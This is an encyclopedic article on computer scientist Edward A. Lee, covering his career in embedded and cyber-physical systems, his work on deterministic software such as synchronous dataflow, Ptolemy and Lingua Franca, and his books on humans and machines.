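# Edward A. Lee: from embedded systems engineering to books on humans and machines

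## Lee's education, posts, companies and honors

Edward Ashford Lee (born 1957) is an American electrical engineer and computer scientist who joined the faculty of the University of California, Berkeley, in 1986. Most of his work concerns software that must act on the physical world at the right moment, in a modem, a car or a robot. Engineers know him best for arguing that such software should be built on deterministic models, which allow exactly one behavior for a given starting state and inputs. He led the development of two open-source packages, Ptolemy and Lingua Franca, and has written two books for general readers about people and technology, *Plato and the Nerd* (2017) and *The Coevolution* (2020).

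Lee's books brought him into the debate about AI from an unusual direction, since his field is not machine learning. TU Wien CAIML's *Edward A. Lee*, a short biography from an AI center in Vienna, describes him as having worked on software systems for 40 years and only recently turned to philosophical and social questions. People in the AI debate disagree over whether engineers can build machines whose behavior they can predict, and whether anybody is really steering the technology. Before he wrote his first book for a general audience, Lee had spent decades working on prediction in systems where a late answer counts as wrong. That work is useful background for judging his views on AI.

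Three engineering terms come up throughout Lee's career. An embedded system is a computer inside a larger device whose main job is not general computing, such as a car or a modem. Digital signal processing (DSP) is computation on streams of measurements such as sound or radio signals, often on specialized chips that engineers also call DSPs. In a cyber-physical system, software and networks interact with physical processes, so that timing affects correctness. Caltech's *ICyPhy*, a page on one of the research centers that Lee helped to run, emphasizes feedback, in which the physical process changes what the software computes and the software changes the physical process. For example, a room's temperature determines whether a heating controller's program turns on the heater, which then changes the temperature.

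### From Yale to a Berkeley doctorate

Lee earned a bachelor's degree from Yale in 1979 with a double major in computer science and in engineering and applied science. He had gone back and forth between majors before settling on these two, according to Aichinger-Fankhauser (2022) in *Edward A. Lee Awarded TU Wien Honorary Doctorate*. He then worked at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, in the Advanced Data Communications Laboratory at Holmdel, New Jersey, until 1982. He received a master's degree in electrical engineering and computer science from MIT in 1981, according to the most recent version of his Researchr profile, *Edward Lee*.

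Lee arrived at Bell Labs at a good time, as its first single-chip signal processor, the DSP-1, appeared in May 1979. Computer History Museum's *1979* describes chips of this kind as essentially microprocessors with extra mathematical abilities. BDTI, a consulting firm Lee later helped found, credits him with extensive work on programmable DSPs at Bell Labs and exploratory work on modems and on sending voice and data at the same time.

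A modem turns bits into tones that a telephone line can carry, and back into bits at the other end. In a conventional modem of the 1970s, circuits did the filtering and decoding, so changing a filter meant changing the circuit. In a software-defined modem, the hardware only converts the signal on the line into numbers and a program does the rest, so an engineer can change the modem by editing the program.

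Digital telephony samples a voice line 8,000 times a second, which leaves 125 microseconds to process each sample. Bell's chip needed about 4 microseconds for a second-order section, a standard building block of digital filters, so it could compute 31 of them before the next sample arrived. That was enough to run a slow modem on a single chip. But a program that took 130 microseconds would have been useless even if its arithmetic was correct, because the next sample would have arrived before it finished. Programmers can't express this time limit in ordinary programming languages, and Lee would spend much of his later career on that problem.

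He moved to Berkeley for his doctorate, which he finished in 1986 under David Messerschmitt, a specialist in digital communications. Programmers of early digital signal processors mostly wrote by hand in the low-level instructions of one particular chip and had to keep track of its internal timing. In his thesis, *A Coupled Hardware and Software Architecture for Programmable Digital Signal Processors*, Lee treated the design of the chip and the method of programming it as a single problem. In the same period, he and Messerschmitt developed synchronous dataflow, in which each part of a program consumes and produces a fixed number of data items every time it runs.

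### Berkeley, BDTI and the textbooks

Lee joined the Berkeley faculty the year he received his doctorate and has stayed there since. In 1987 he received the National Science Foundation's Presidential Young Investigator Award, which is for promising researchers early in their careers.

Lee's first company, Berkeley Design Technology, Inc. (BDTI), traces its origin to 1991, as an extension of its founders' Berkeley work on tools, methods and chip designs for DSP. One of the other founders, Jeff Bier, who became the firm's president, had worked on Gabriel, a Berkeley project for designing signal-processing programs at a higher level than chip instructions. The founding year sometimes appears as 1992. The *History of the Alliance* page of the Edge AI and Vision Alliance, an industry group that BDTI founded and still manages, uses that date, but to describe how long clients have trusted the firm.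 BDTI's own account of when it started is better evidence for the founding year.

BDTI independently evaluates processors. Chipmakers can advertise how many instructions a processor executes each second, but the figure may mean little to a buyer, because an instruction on one chip can do several times the work of an instruction on another. So the firm compares how processors perform on fixed tasks, which include small pieces of signal processing and whole applications, such as decoding compressed video or receiving a digital radio signal. BDTI sells its analysis, along with advice on product design and marketing, to semiconductor companies, electronics makers and investors. Since the founding, Lee has served as senior technical adviser and never left the university to run the firm.

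The IEEE, the engineers' professional body, made Lee a Fellow in 1994 for "design methodologies and programming techniques for real-time digital signal processing systems", according to the IEEE Communications Society's *IEEE Fellows Elevated as of 1 January 1994*. The citation fits his work in this period. It recognizes a way of working, whereas most of the other new Fellows on that list were chosen for a device, a network or a piece of communication theory.

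Lee has also written a good deal for students and practicing engineers. Researchr lists seven of his books, five of them technical. *Digital Communication* (1988), with Messerschmitt, had three editions by 2004, and John Barry joined as a third author for the last. *Software Synthesis from Dataflow Graphs* (1996), with Shuvra Bhattacharyya and Praveen Murthy, is a monograph on automatically generating programs from diagrams of data flow. *DSP Processor Fundamentals* (1997), with Phil Lapsley and Bier, covers the architecture and features of the chips that BDTI evaluates.

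The two later textbooks are broader. *Structure and Interpretation of Signals and Systems* (2003), with Pravin Varaiya, introduces the mathematics of signals. *Introduction to Embedded Systems*, with Sanjit Seshia, reached its second edition in 2017, and its subtitle, *A Cyber-Physical Systems Approach*, reflects where Lee's interests had moved by then. Lee also edited a 2014 volume on the Ptolemy software, though the listed editor is Claudius Ptolemaeus, the second-century astronomer.

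Lee won the Frederick Emmons Terman Award in 1997, when he had written only some of those books. The award goes each year to an outstanding young teacher of electrical or computer engineering, according to the American Society for Engineering Education's *Frederick Emmons Terman Award*. It is named after the Stanford professor who urged his students William Hewlett and David Packard to go into business together. The award recognizes contributions to the profession through teaching, so it is separate evidence from the IEEE's judgment of his research.

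Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer science department has two divisions. Between 2005 and 2008, Lee chaired the Electrical Engineering Division and then the whole department. He held the Robert S. Pepper Distinguished Professorship from 2006 until 2018.

### The research centers: CHESS, TerraSwarm and iCyPhy

From the 2000s on, Lee worked largely through research centers, whose subjects widened along with his, from software inside a device to software spread over networks of devices.

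He was a director of CHESS, the Center for Hybrid and Embedded Software Systems at Berkeley. A hybrid system combines continuous change with sudden switching. A bouncing ball, for example, falls along a continuous curve, and its velocity reverses at the moment of impact. Most machines under software control are hybrid systems because the machine moves continuously while the program makes decisions at separate instants.

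The TerraSwarm Research Center opened on January 15, 2013, with Lee as its director. It studied what happens when networked sensors, and actuators such as motors and valves, are everywhere. TerraSwarm Research Center's *Professor Edward A. Lee receives 2016 Achievement and Leadership Award* (2016) mentions both the "huge potential" of this and its risks. The center's funding came through a program of the Semiconductor Research Corporation, a consortium of chip companies. CITRIS's *Edward Lee*, a profile from a University of California research institute, puts the number of participating universities at nine. Lee received the 2016 award from the IEEE's committee on real-time systems, which specializes in software that has to meet deadlines.

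iCyPhy, the Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems center, is the one that Lee still directs. Its founding date is hard to pin down. iCyPhy gives none on its own page, and the safest statement is that the center was at work by 2013, the year of the earliest papers on Caltech's list. That list also settles who the early partners were: two universities, Berkeley and Caltech, and two companies, IBM and United Technologies, then a large maker of aircraft engines and building equipment.

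*Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, a conference paper on the iCyPhy partnership, calls it "pre-competitive", which means that companies share the cost of general methods they can all use, but still compete on products. Member companies pay for projects, work with the researchers and take the results to market. iCyPhy holds that the models used by mechanical, chemical and electrical engineers and those used by computer scientists "do not combine easily", so cyber-physical systems need a discipline of their own. Lee has made the same claim in many other places.

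For its share of the work, Richard Murray's group at Caltech worked on the design of aircraft electrical systems. Engineers who design such a system have to decide which generator feeds which equipment, and what should switch over when a generator fails. They usually started with requirements in ordinary prose, designed the switching logic by hand, tested it at great expense and redesigned it when the tests revealed faults. Murray's group wanted to write the requirements in a formal logic and have an algorithm produce switching logic that satisfies them. The group also planned to try its methods on problems from the sponsoring industries to find the gaps.

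### Retirement from teaching, and Xronos

Lee retired from teaching in 2018 to work full time on research and writing. He became Distinguished Professor Emeritus and is also Professor of the Graduate School, a title Berkeley gives to retired faculty who remain active in research. The university awarded him the Berkeley Citation in February 2018. Forty of his doctoral students have completed their degrees.

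Lee also co-founded a second company, Xronos, which makes software for robots. It probably dates from after 2022, since a full biography of Lee published that year by EDAA, a European electronic design association, lists BDTI but not Xronos. Marten Lohstroh, who developed the reactor model of programming with Lee and wrote a Berkeley dissertation on it in 2020, represents the company publicly. Intelligent Machine Guild's *Building Reliable, Deterministic Robotics with Xronos*, an invitation to an online talk, lists Lohstroh as founder and describes the problem the company is trying to solve. A robot's software consists of many components that run at once, often on different computers, and developers struggle to control their timing. Xronos aims to make such programs deterministic by design while working with the tools roboticists already have.

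AI is part of the product from the start. The talk was to include a live demonstration in which a description in everyday language becomes running robot behavior within minutes. Xronos's published benchmarks use a self-driving application and measure, among other things, how long a trained model takes to process its input once (inference). Lee led the development of Lingua Franca, a programming language for coordinating software components, and the benchmarks build on earlier research with it. So Lee's current commercial interest is partly in making the software around AI models in machines behave predictably.

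### Honors since 2022

Two of Lee's 2022 honors recognized a lifetime's work. The European Design and Automation Association (EDAA) gave him its Achievement Award, which is reserved for people whose innovations have changed how engineers design electronic systems. His Berkeley colleagues Robert Brayton and Alberto Sangiovanni-Vincentelli had already won it. ACM SIGBED, the embedded-systems group of the main professional society for computing, gave him its Technical Achievement Award, created that year for "significant and sustained contributions" to embedded, real-time and cyber-physical systems.

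TU Wien, Vienna's technical university, gave Lee an honorary doctorate on May 17, 2022. Gerti Kappel, the dean of informatics, cited his work on cyber-physical systems, embedded systems and the semantics of programming languages (the exact rules for what a program does when it runs). She also praised his writing on humans and machines, and Aichinger-Fankhauser's account of the ceremony lists philosophy of technology and digital humanism beside computer science among the grounds for the degree. Lee had sat on the faculty's international advisory board, and at the time he was a guest professor there and held a fellowship in digital humanism, a movement to develop digital technology around human interests. The degree is good evidence that his philosophical work had found an academic audience, although he had helped to build that audience.

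In 2026, two conferences gave Lee test-of-time awards for older papers. One was HSCC, the main conference on hybrid systems, where a committee of three well-known scientists chooses among papers at least ten years old that opened new directions of research or brought new applications into the field. Lee's profile gives the winning paper's year, 2005, but not its title. It is probably *Operational Semantics of Hybrid Systems* (Lee and Zheng, 2005), which appeared in that year's HSCC proceedings.

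In that paper, Lee and Haiyang Zheng treat the description of a hybrid system as a program that a computer can run. A simulator moves through time in small steps, and the bouncing ball may hit the floor between two of them. Running the description therefore requires a rule for finding the moment of impact, and another for what happens first if several things switch at that moment. Without such rules, two simulators can produce different behavior from the same description, and an engineer can't tell which is right.

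ICCPS, a conference on cyber-physical systems, announced the other award in Saint-Malo, France, in May 2026. It honors "Cyber-physical system design contracts" (2013), which Lee wrote with Patricia Derler, Stavros Tripakis and Martin Törngren. According to Digital Futures' *Influential cyber-physical systems paper earns ICCPS Test-of-Time Award for Martin Törngren* (2026), Törngren, of the Swedish university KTH, had been thinking about the problem since the 1990s and developed the ideas further on a sabbatical at Berkeley in 2011 and 2012. The citation, also reproduced in TECoSA's *Martin Törngren receives ICCPS Test-of-Time Award* (2026), praises the paper's "pioneering inter-domain design contracts".

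A design contract in this sense is an explicit agreement between engineers from different fields. For example, a control engineer may have calculated that a car's brake controller is stable if it gets a new wheel-speed reading every ten milliseconds and acts on it within two. A software engineer who doesn't know those numbers can add a feature that delays the reading and makes the brakes worse, even though no line of the control program has changed. With a contract, the software engineer promises to meet both timing limits, and the control engineer promises stability if they are met. Each can then work alone, and both know which changes they have to discuss.

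## Lee's engineering work and the case for deterministic software

Lee's main position as an engineer is that software acting on the physical world needs deterministic models underneath it, even though the world is uncertain. He treats determinism as a property of models, not of physical things, so his argument doesn't require a predictable world. He accepts that brakes wear out, sensors pick up noise and children run into the road, and that no useful model of all that allows only one future.

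### Models and the things they describe

An engineer can model a weight hanging on a spring with a differential equation. In *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lee (2015) points out that an engineer who calls the system stable has proved something about the equation rather than the physical weight and spring. He calls this the Kopetz principle, after the Viennese computer scientist Hermann Kopetz. A computer program is also a model, of what the electrons in a chip should do. The program defines exactly one result for each input, even if the chip overheats or a particle flips a bit in its memory.

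Scientists correct a model that doesn't match the world, whereas engineers throw away a chip that doesn't match its design. So in *Resurrecting Laplace's Demon*, a talk in Bamberg, Lee (2016) asked whether engineers can build cyber-physical systems that match a deterministic model with high probability. His best evidence that they can is digital chips, which follow their logic billions of times a second for years, even though the physics inside them is noisy and partly random.

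Deterministic models are useful in practice because each test has one right answer. If a model allows several behaviors, a tester who sees something odd can't tell whether it is a fault. Lee makes the same point about robustness, arguing that a system can't recover from a fault unless its designers have defined what counts as one.

Cyber-physical systems are hard to make deterministic because two deterministic models can combine into a nondeterministic one. The equation for a brake has one solution and the brake's program has one result, but the program doesn't specify how long it takes to run, so the brake may act at different times from one run to the next. In *Cyber-Physical Systems*, a position paper for a National Science Foundation workshop, Lee (2006) blamed the abstractions of computing, which leave out the passage of time and the fact that many things happen at once. Lee has tried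 to put both back in most of his projects.

Lee acknowledges that determinism has limits. A chaotic system can be deterministic but unpredictable. Deterministic models also have gaps. For example, if two billiard balls of different mass hit a third from opposite sides at the same instant, Newton's laws allow more than one outcome. In *Determinism*, Lee (2021) reviews results showing that any collection of models rich enough to include Newton's laws has gaps like this. In the Bamberg talk, he also listed deep learning among the systems that may be too complex for deterministic models. His advice was to use determinism where possible and "back off only when you can't".

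### Synchronous dataflow

A model of computation is the set of rules that determine when the parts of a program run and how they exchange data. Lee's first important model was synchronous dataflow, which he and Messerschmitt published in 1987. In this model, each part takes in and puts out a fixed number of items every time it runs. Each link between two parts is a queue, and a part can run once its incoming queues hold enough items. *Introduction to Synchronous Dataflow*, a University of Texas lecture, also lists the rule that the flow of data can't depend on the data's values, which is the model's main restriction.

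Suppose part A produces 2 items per run and part B consumes 3. If A runs a times and B runs b times, the queue between them returns to its starting level only if 2a = 3b. The smallest positive solution is a = 3 and b = 2, so a tool can work out a schedule before the program starts, and the program can repeat it forever. The order of the runs affects how much memory the queue needs. With AABAB, the queue holds 2, 4, 1, 3 and then 0 items, so it needs room for 4. With AAABB, it holds 2, 4, 6, 3 and then 0, so it needs room for 6.

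A second link from A to B, on which A produces 1 item per run and B consumes 1, would balance only if a = b. Combined with 2a = 3b, the only solution is a = b = 0, which means the program never runs. Repeating the old schedule would eventually fill the memory, because each round A would put 3 items on the new link and B would remove only 2.

Lee and Messerschmitt turned this into a general test. It uses a matrix with a row for each link and a column for each part, with production positive and consumption negative. In this example, the rows are (2, −3) and (1, −1). A balanced schedule is a list of run counts that gives zero when multiplied by the matrix. If the program is connected and has n parts, such a schedule exists only when the matrix has rank n − 1 (n − 1 independent rows). The example has two parts and two independent rows, so it fails. A program that passes can still get stuck if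 two parts in a loop each need the other's output first, and the programmer then has to place some starting items in the loop. The check is automatic, whereas no algorithm can always determine whether a program in an ordinary language will run forever in limited memory.

### The Ptolemy project

Synchronous dataflow works well for an audio filter but badly for a telephone network, where calls arrive at irregular times. Ptolemy, which Lee's group began around 1990, let an engineer combine both kinds of system in one design. In the first version, a dataflow filter could run inside a simulation driven by irregular events. The software ran each part under its own rules and passed data between them.

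Ptolemy II, a later version written in Java, made the choice of rules visible. The engineer draws a diagram and adds a block called a director, which sets the diagram's model of computation. A diagram can contain other diagrams with different directors. For the heater described earlier, an engineer could use differential equations for the room's temperature, a state machine for the switch and timed events for the network between them.

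People outside Berkeley used the project's software. The test-equipment company Agilent sold a signal-processing simulator based on the first version. Researchers at three other University of California campuses built Kepler, a system for scientific workflows, on Ptolemy II. A scientist using Kepler connects boxes that fetch data, analyze it and plot the results, and a director runs them in a suitable order.

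### "The Problem with Threads"

A thread is a sequence of instructions that runs alongside other threads and shares memory with them. In the mid-2000s, chipmakers were putting several processor cores on each chip and urging programmers to use more threads. Lee (2006) argued in *The problem with threads* that programmers should give up threads as a programming model.

In one of Lee's examples, a thermostat stores a target temperature and then sends it to a display. Thread 1 sets the target to 18 degrees at about the same time as thread 2 sets it to 21. Thread 1 stores 18, thread 2 stores 21 and updates the display, and then thread 1 updates the display to 18. The thermostat now holds 21, but the display shows 18. Two threads with two steps each can interleave in six ways, two of which end in a mismatch. With ten steps each, there are 184,756 ways, and a tester may never see the bad ones.

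The usual remedy is a lock, which keeps other threads out until one has finished. But if each of two threads holds a lock that the other needs, both stop forever in a deadlock. Lee's own group wrote the core of Ptolemy II in early 2000, had concurrency experts review it and ran tests that covered every line. People used it widely for four years before it deadlocked in April 2004.

Lee objected that threads start out wildly nondeterministic and programmers have to remove the nondeterminism they don't want. He wanted to start from deterministic parts and add nondeterminism only where a program needs it. To demonstrate this, he drew a version of the notification problem in Ptolemy II in which the only nondeterminism came from one block that the programmer had deliberately added. He also thought programmers wouldn't abandon familiar languages, so he proposed coordination languages, which describe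 only how components interact and leave the rest to Java or C++.

Lee also predicted that multicore chips would expose the hidden bugs, and that if programmers used threads more intensively, the next generation of computers would become "nearly unusable". That didn't happen, even though multicore chips are now standard in phones and threads are still widely used. The essay has held up much better as an explanation of why these bugs are so hard to find.

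### Precision-timed processors, reactors and Lingua Franca

Lee's group worked on timing as well as order. An ordinary processor keeps recently used data in a fast memory called a cache, so the same instruction may take a few cycles or hundreds, depending on what ran before it. Precision-timed (PRET) processors replace the cache with fast memory that the program controls, and they switch between threads in a fixed pattern so that one can't delay another. Lee presented PRET as an existence proof, and it does show that software can have timing as exact as a circuit's. But chipmakers may not be willing to give up average speed for that precision, and the makers of mainstream processors haven't done so.

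A companion project, Ptides, dealt with several computers on a network. Each event carries a timestamp from a synchronized clock. Suppose computing takes at most C, the network delay is at most L and the clocks differ by at most E. A computer can then safely process an event with timestamp T once its own clock passes T + C + L + E, because no earlier event can still be on its way. If the three limits are 2, 5 and 1 milliseconds, the wait is 8 milliseconds. Google's engineers independently developed a very similar technique for Spanner, a worldwide database.

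Marten Lohstroh, Lee and others built these ideas into reactors, software components that exchange time-stamped events and react to them in a fixed order. *Toward a Lingua Franca for Deterministic Concurrent Systems* (Lohstroh, Menard and colleagues, 2021) compares reactors with actors, a popular kind of component that runs alongside others and sends them messages. Suppose a bank account is empty, one customer deposits $20 and another withdraws $10 a second later. If the account is an actor, the withdrawal may arrive first and be refused. A reactor processes the deposit first because its timestamp is earlier. If the timestamps are equal, the order in the source code determines which is processed first. Reactors solve the thermostat's problem in the same way, since the thermostat and the display handle both settings in the same order.

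Lingua Franca is the coordination language for reactors, and programmers write the reactions in C, C++, Python, TypeScript or Rust. A program can't determine when a customer will press a button, so Lingua Franca timestamps each outside event from the local clock when it arrives and treats the timestamp as part of the input. Outside events remain unpredictable, but the program has one correct behavior for any given set of timestamped inputs, so an engineer who has recorded the inputs to a failure can replay it.

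### Is determinism slower?

Most distributed software doesn't work this way, for good reasons. A program that handles messages as they arrive doesn't have to wait for a slower one to cross the network, and if a link fails, the other parts keep running. Lee's own group acknowledges in *Strongly-Consistent Distributed Discrete-event Systems* (Donovan, Jellum and colleagues, 2024) that engineers have used systems of Lingua Franca's type for decades in simulation but rarely to run real-time systems, largely because networks are unreliable.

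In *High-Performance Deterministic Concurrency using Lingua Franca*, Menard, Chorlian and colleagues (2023) tested the objection about speed on a single computer. They rewrote 22 of the 30 Savina benchmark programs for actor systems in Lingua Franca, but left two out of the comparison because of flaws in the benchmarks. With 20 threads, Lingua Franca was on average 1.85 times as fast as Akka and 1.42 times as fast as CAF, both well-optimized actor frameworks.

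Lingua Franca did best on programs whose components have to coordinate, such as one that simulates bank transactions. The actor versions send extra messages to keep things in order, while Lingua Franca's scheduler already has a map of which reactions depend on which and can run independent ones in parallel. CAF was faster at passing a message back and forth between two components, and Akka did best on two other simple tests.

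The comparison with CAF is more convincing because both programs are in C++, whereas Akka runs on Java's virtual machine. The eight missing benchmarks also limit the results, because they create new components while they run, as plenty of server software does, and Lingua Franca didn't fully support that. Still, for programs with a fixed structure on one machine, the results are strong evidence that deterministic software doesn't have to be slow.

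### The CAL theorem and the price of consistency

Networks are a harder problem. In 2000, the computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed the CAP theorem: when a network splits, a distributed system has to give up either consistency (its computers agree on shared data) or availability (they respond to requests). Lee, Bateni and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem*, replaced the all-or-nothing split with latency, a delay that can have any length, and called the result the CAL theorem. In the notation of Lee, Akella and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency vs. Availability in Distributed Real-Time Systems*, it reads:

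Aᵢ = max(Oᵢ, maxⱼ(Lᵢⱼ − Cᵢⱼ))

Aᵢ is the longest that computer i takes to respond to an outside request, and Oᵢ is how long it must wait before processing its own new inputs. Lᵢⱼ is the delay from computer j to computer i, including computing time and clock error. Cᵢⱼ is how out of date i's copy of j's data may be. If Oᵢ is zero, the delay is 30 milliseconds and the designer accepts data that is 10 milliseconds old, the longest response time is 20 milliseconds. Accepting 30-millisecond-old data reduces it to zero. If the network fails, the delay becomes infinite, so either the response time or the age of the data must become infinite too, which is Brewer's result.

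The right choice depends on the application. Self-driving cars at a four-way intersection must agree on whose turn it is, so they should wait if the network slows down. A brake pedal should work at once, even if the car's vision system hasn't finished processing the latest image.

In *Maxwait*, Paladino, Li and Lee (2026) turn this choice into a setting for how long each component waits for other inputs after an event's timestamp. For a remotely operated aircraft door, where a camera checks for a boarding ramp, they set no limit on the wait because the emergency slide inflates if the door opens before the system has disarmed it. For an emergency brake that combines radar and lidar (a laser sensor), the wait is 50 milliseconds when both readings are due and zero when only the lidar's is. If a message arrives after the wait has ended, the program runs a fault handler written by the programmer.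 The guarantee therefore holds only while delays stay within the limits, but the program can detect when they don't.

The best rival approach avoids waiting by making order irrelevant. If an account only ever adds and subtracts, two copies of it end up with the same balance whatever order the messages arrive in. But this works only if the bank allows every withdrawal. In Paladino and colleagues' example, the bank refuses overdrafts and charges a $30 penalty. If the account holds $50, a $50 deposit followed by an $80 withdrawal leaves $20. In the other order, the bank refuses the withdrawal, charges the penalty and then adds the deposit, which leaves $70. Paladino and colleagues' compromise is a cash machine that responds in about 30 milliseconds from a local estimate, with errors that last at most 20 seconds if network delays stay under 10 seconds.

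The CAL theorem partly supports Lee's critics, because it proves that no distributed system can avoid giving up some consistency or availability as latency grows. But this trade-off also applies to nondeterministic systems, and their designers don't have to write down which of the two they favored.

### Trials in factories and robots

*Exploration of Approaches for Robustness and Safety* (Quiros, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a report made public in April 2025, describes how Siemens and Berkeley tried Lingua Franca on factory automation. One design connects a robot arm to an emergency stop button and to a camera system that detects people. The arm has to respond to the button within 3 milliseconds, so it can't wait for slow image processing. The designers therefore added 10 milliseconds to the timestamps of the camera's messages. As long as detection and transmission take less than that, the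 arm never has to wait for them.

The team also built a working demonstration in which a robot follows a panel along a conveyor, finds a hole with its camera and drives in a screw. They didn't pursue an emergency stop that runs over an ordinary network, for reasons largely unrelated to whether Lee is right about software. Current standards call for dedicated wiring, and companies are reluctant to change safety systems they have already certified.

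The most direct test so far involves ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots whose components communicate by publishing and subscribing to messages. The order of these messages can matter. If a self-driving car's software processes "reverse" before "stop", the car may try to reverse at speed. Teper, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca*, built a tool that runs existing ROS 2 code unchanged under Lingua Franca. They tested it on a synthetic model of a self-driving system with 24 components, running each version 20 times for a minute each.

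The researchers checked the order in which 15 pairs of data streams reached the planning component. Under ordinary ROS 2, the order shifted noticeably between runs for 12 pairs, and for three of those it flipped almost completely. Under Lingua Franca, the order was identical every time.

Once the system had settled down, however, Lingua Franca was slower on average than ROS 2. The average time from laser reading to control signal was about 101 milliseconds in every Lingua Franca run, while under ROS 2 it ranged from 2.8 to 87.4 milliseconds across runs. The worst-case delays were almost the same, at about 102 milliseconds. During startup, ROS 2 had delays of up to 1,455 milliseconds, but Lingua Franca never went above about 102.

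The cause is a pair of timers that each fire every 100 milliseconds. Lingua Franca fires them together, so each laser reading arrives just too late for the planner and waits a full period until the planner runs again. In ROS 2, the gap between the timers depends on when each component happened to start. Lingua Franca lets a developer set that gap, and a better setting could probably cut the delay, but the experiment didn't include one. An engineer who has to guarantee a response time would likely prefer the constant 101 milliseconds, because a safety case has to assume the worst-case delay anyway.

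The tool also can't convert every ROS 2 program. It rejects those in which several components publish to the same channel, a component stops to wait for a reply, or the structure changes while the program runs.

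## How Lee came to write books about people and technology

Lee turned to philosophy and society around 2015, when he was in his late fifties and directing the TerraSwarm center. He dated the change to about eight years earlier in Lee and Steffen's *Let's Talk AI with Edward A. Lee*, an interview at a 2023 conference on AI. He called writing the two books a "transformative learning experience" that pushed him to learn about other disciplines. He kept working in engineering and describes the two lines of work as complementary.

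Lee's books seem at first to conflict. He celebrates engineers as creators in *Plato and the Nerd* (2017), but argues in *The Coevolution* (2020) that programmers deserve much less credit for their programs than they think.

### Creating rather than discovering

Lee took the title *Plato and the Nerd* from a section heading in Nassim Nicholas Taleb's *The Black Swan*. Plato stands for the view that truths exist independently of people, who can only discover them. Lee explains on the book's website that his nerd is a subjective and even quirky person who creates knowledge and technology. The distinction matters because specialists who mistake their field's habits for eternal truths will resist better ideas. Lee warns that each technical specialty adopts its assumptions without noticing and then becomes slow to change.

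Software is Lee's best example, because physics limits programmers so little. According to the publisher's description, reproduced in Porchlight Books' *Plato and the Nerd*, human imagination limits progress, rather than physics. This idea fits Lee's view of engineering, in which the model comes before the chip, so someone has to invent the model.

Lee's own research suggests that this account is incomplete. He and Messerschmitt invented the rules of synchronous dataflow and could have chosen others. But those rules then determined which programs have a balanced schedule, and the two had to work that out, as mathematicians do. Engineers seem to create their models and then discover what follows from them, and a follower of Plato could accept much of that.

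The book's cover adapts M. C. Escher's *Drawing Hands*, in which two hands draw each other. In Lee's version, one hand is a robot's and the other is his own. He argues that technology makes people what they are, in a cultural rather than genetic sense, as much as people make technology. Clothing, for example, began as protection and became part of identity and social standing. The 2017 book therefore already contained the idea of coevolution, in which people and technology shape each other. In a May 2018 talk in Sweden, Mälardalen University's *Symbiosis or Annihilation* (2018), Lee presented the book as a start on understanding how technology and society evolve.

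### Is a mind digital information?

*Plato and the Nerd* also contains an argument about minds. Many people in computing believe that a mind is digital information, so that a long enough string of bits could represent it completely. Lee argues that nobody can test this. He relies on a theorem that Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published in 1948. In its best-known form, it reads:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

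C is the largest number of bits per second that a channel can carry reliably, B is its bandwidth in hertz, and S/N is the strength of the signal divided by the strength of the noise. A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can carry about 30,000 bits per second. Without noise, there would be no limit, and a single voltage could in principle carry infinitely many digits.

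A measurement is a channel too, from the thing measured to the person measuring it. Every instrument is noisy, so every reading delivers a finite number of bits, even if the mind being measured contains more than any finite number. No experiment of this kind could prove the digital theory false. Lee calls the theory a faith. In *Are Real Numbers Real?* (2017), a post on the book's website, he concludes that it isn't scientific by the standard of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific claim must be refutable by experiment.

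This argument counters the claim that science has shown minds are digital, but it doesn't show that they aren't. The theory that minds are not digital is equally hard to test, because confirming it would also take a measurement without noise. Shannon's theorem also supports an objection to Lee. Neurons send each other signals through noisy channels, so only a finite number of bits gets from one to the next. An engineer copying a brain might need to reproduce only the detail that gets through, and a digital copy could then behave like the original even if the original was not digital.

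Lee's supporting argument from inheritance is weaker. Reproduction is a noisy channel, so parents can pass on only a finite amount of information. Children don't inherit their parents' minds, which Lee points out is what we would expect if minds don't fit into finitely many bits. But children don't inherit the files on their parents' laptops either, which are digital. A simpler explanation is that the body has no known way of writing what a person remembers into DNA.

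In *The Coevolution*, Lee left out most of the mathematics and called the belief dataism, a word he borrowed from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. He explained the new version in a 2020 interview, FUTURES Podcast's *Coevolution of Humans and Machines w/ Edward A. Lee*. He was willing to assume that the brain is a machine and that the mind is information, but denied that either has to be digital. Computer scientists often cite the universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can imitate any other Turing machine. Lee answers that all Turing machines work in separate steps on discrete data, and that a brain may be a different kind of machine.

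He also objected to treating neurons as simple logic circuits because that leaves out the timing of their signals, a complaint he had made about programming languages for years. He drew on the psychologist Esther Thelen, who argued that the mind is the interaction between a brain and its environment. Lee concluded that if a service someday offered to upload a customer's mind to a computer, nobody could ever know whether the upload had worked, except perhaps the customer.

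### From author to source of mutation

For most of his 40 years of writing software, Lee saw his programs as his own creations. In an essay on *The Coevolution* for the website Rorotoko (2020), he compares this to being proud of a bag of groceries he has brought home. The shopper chose the food and carried it in, but supplying it depended almost entirely on farms, factories, roads and a payment system. A programmer likewise depends on a laptop, programming languages, online advice and a lot of code that other people wrote.

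Lee says the thesis first occurred to him when he read the historian George Dyson's description, in *Turing's Cathedral*, of a tour of a Google data center. The thousands of servers seemed to Dyson like a living thing that looked after the people who looked after it. Lee also read Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, and took from him the idea that technology is a new form of life, which Kelly calls the technium. Kelly counted even a musical instrument as living, but Lee thought that went too far, because life is a process and an instrument is only an object. He found software a better fit for the idea because a running program is a process.

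The biologist Lynn Margulis helped with a different problem. Lee had thought that evolution depended on random accidents to DNA, which don't look much like programming. But evolution also combines parts that already work. Lee learned that viruses can carry genes from one microbe to another, which helps bacteria quickly become resistant to antibiotics. Margulis had championed the theory that complex cells arose when one microbe swallowed another and, instead of digesting it, made it part of its own metabolism.

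Lee thinks programmers do the same. They take code from public collections such as GitHub, copy solutions from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and use libraries, which are packages of ready-made functions. Their own code is often a small part of the result. Most programs then fall out of use, including most of Lee's own, which sit in backup storage. The ones that spread may become libraries or programming tools, which shape how the next programmers think. Lee said in 2020 that his tools had made him orders of magnitude more productive than he had been ten years earlier.

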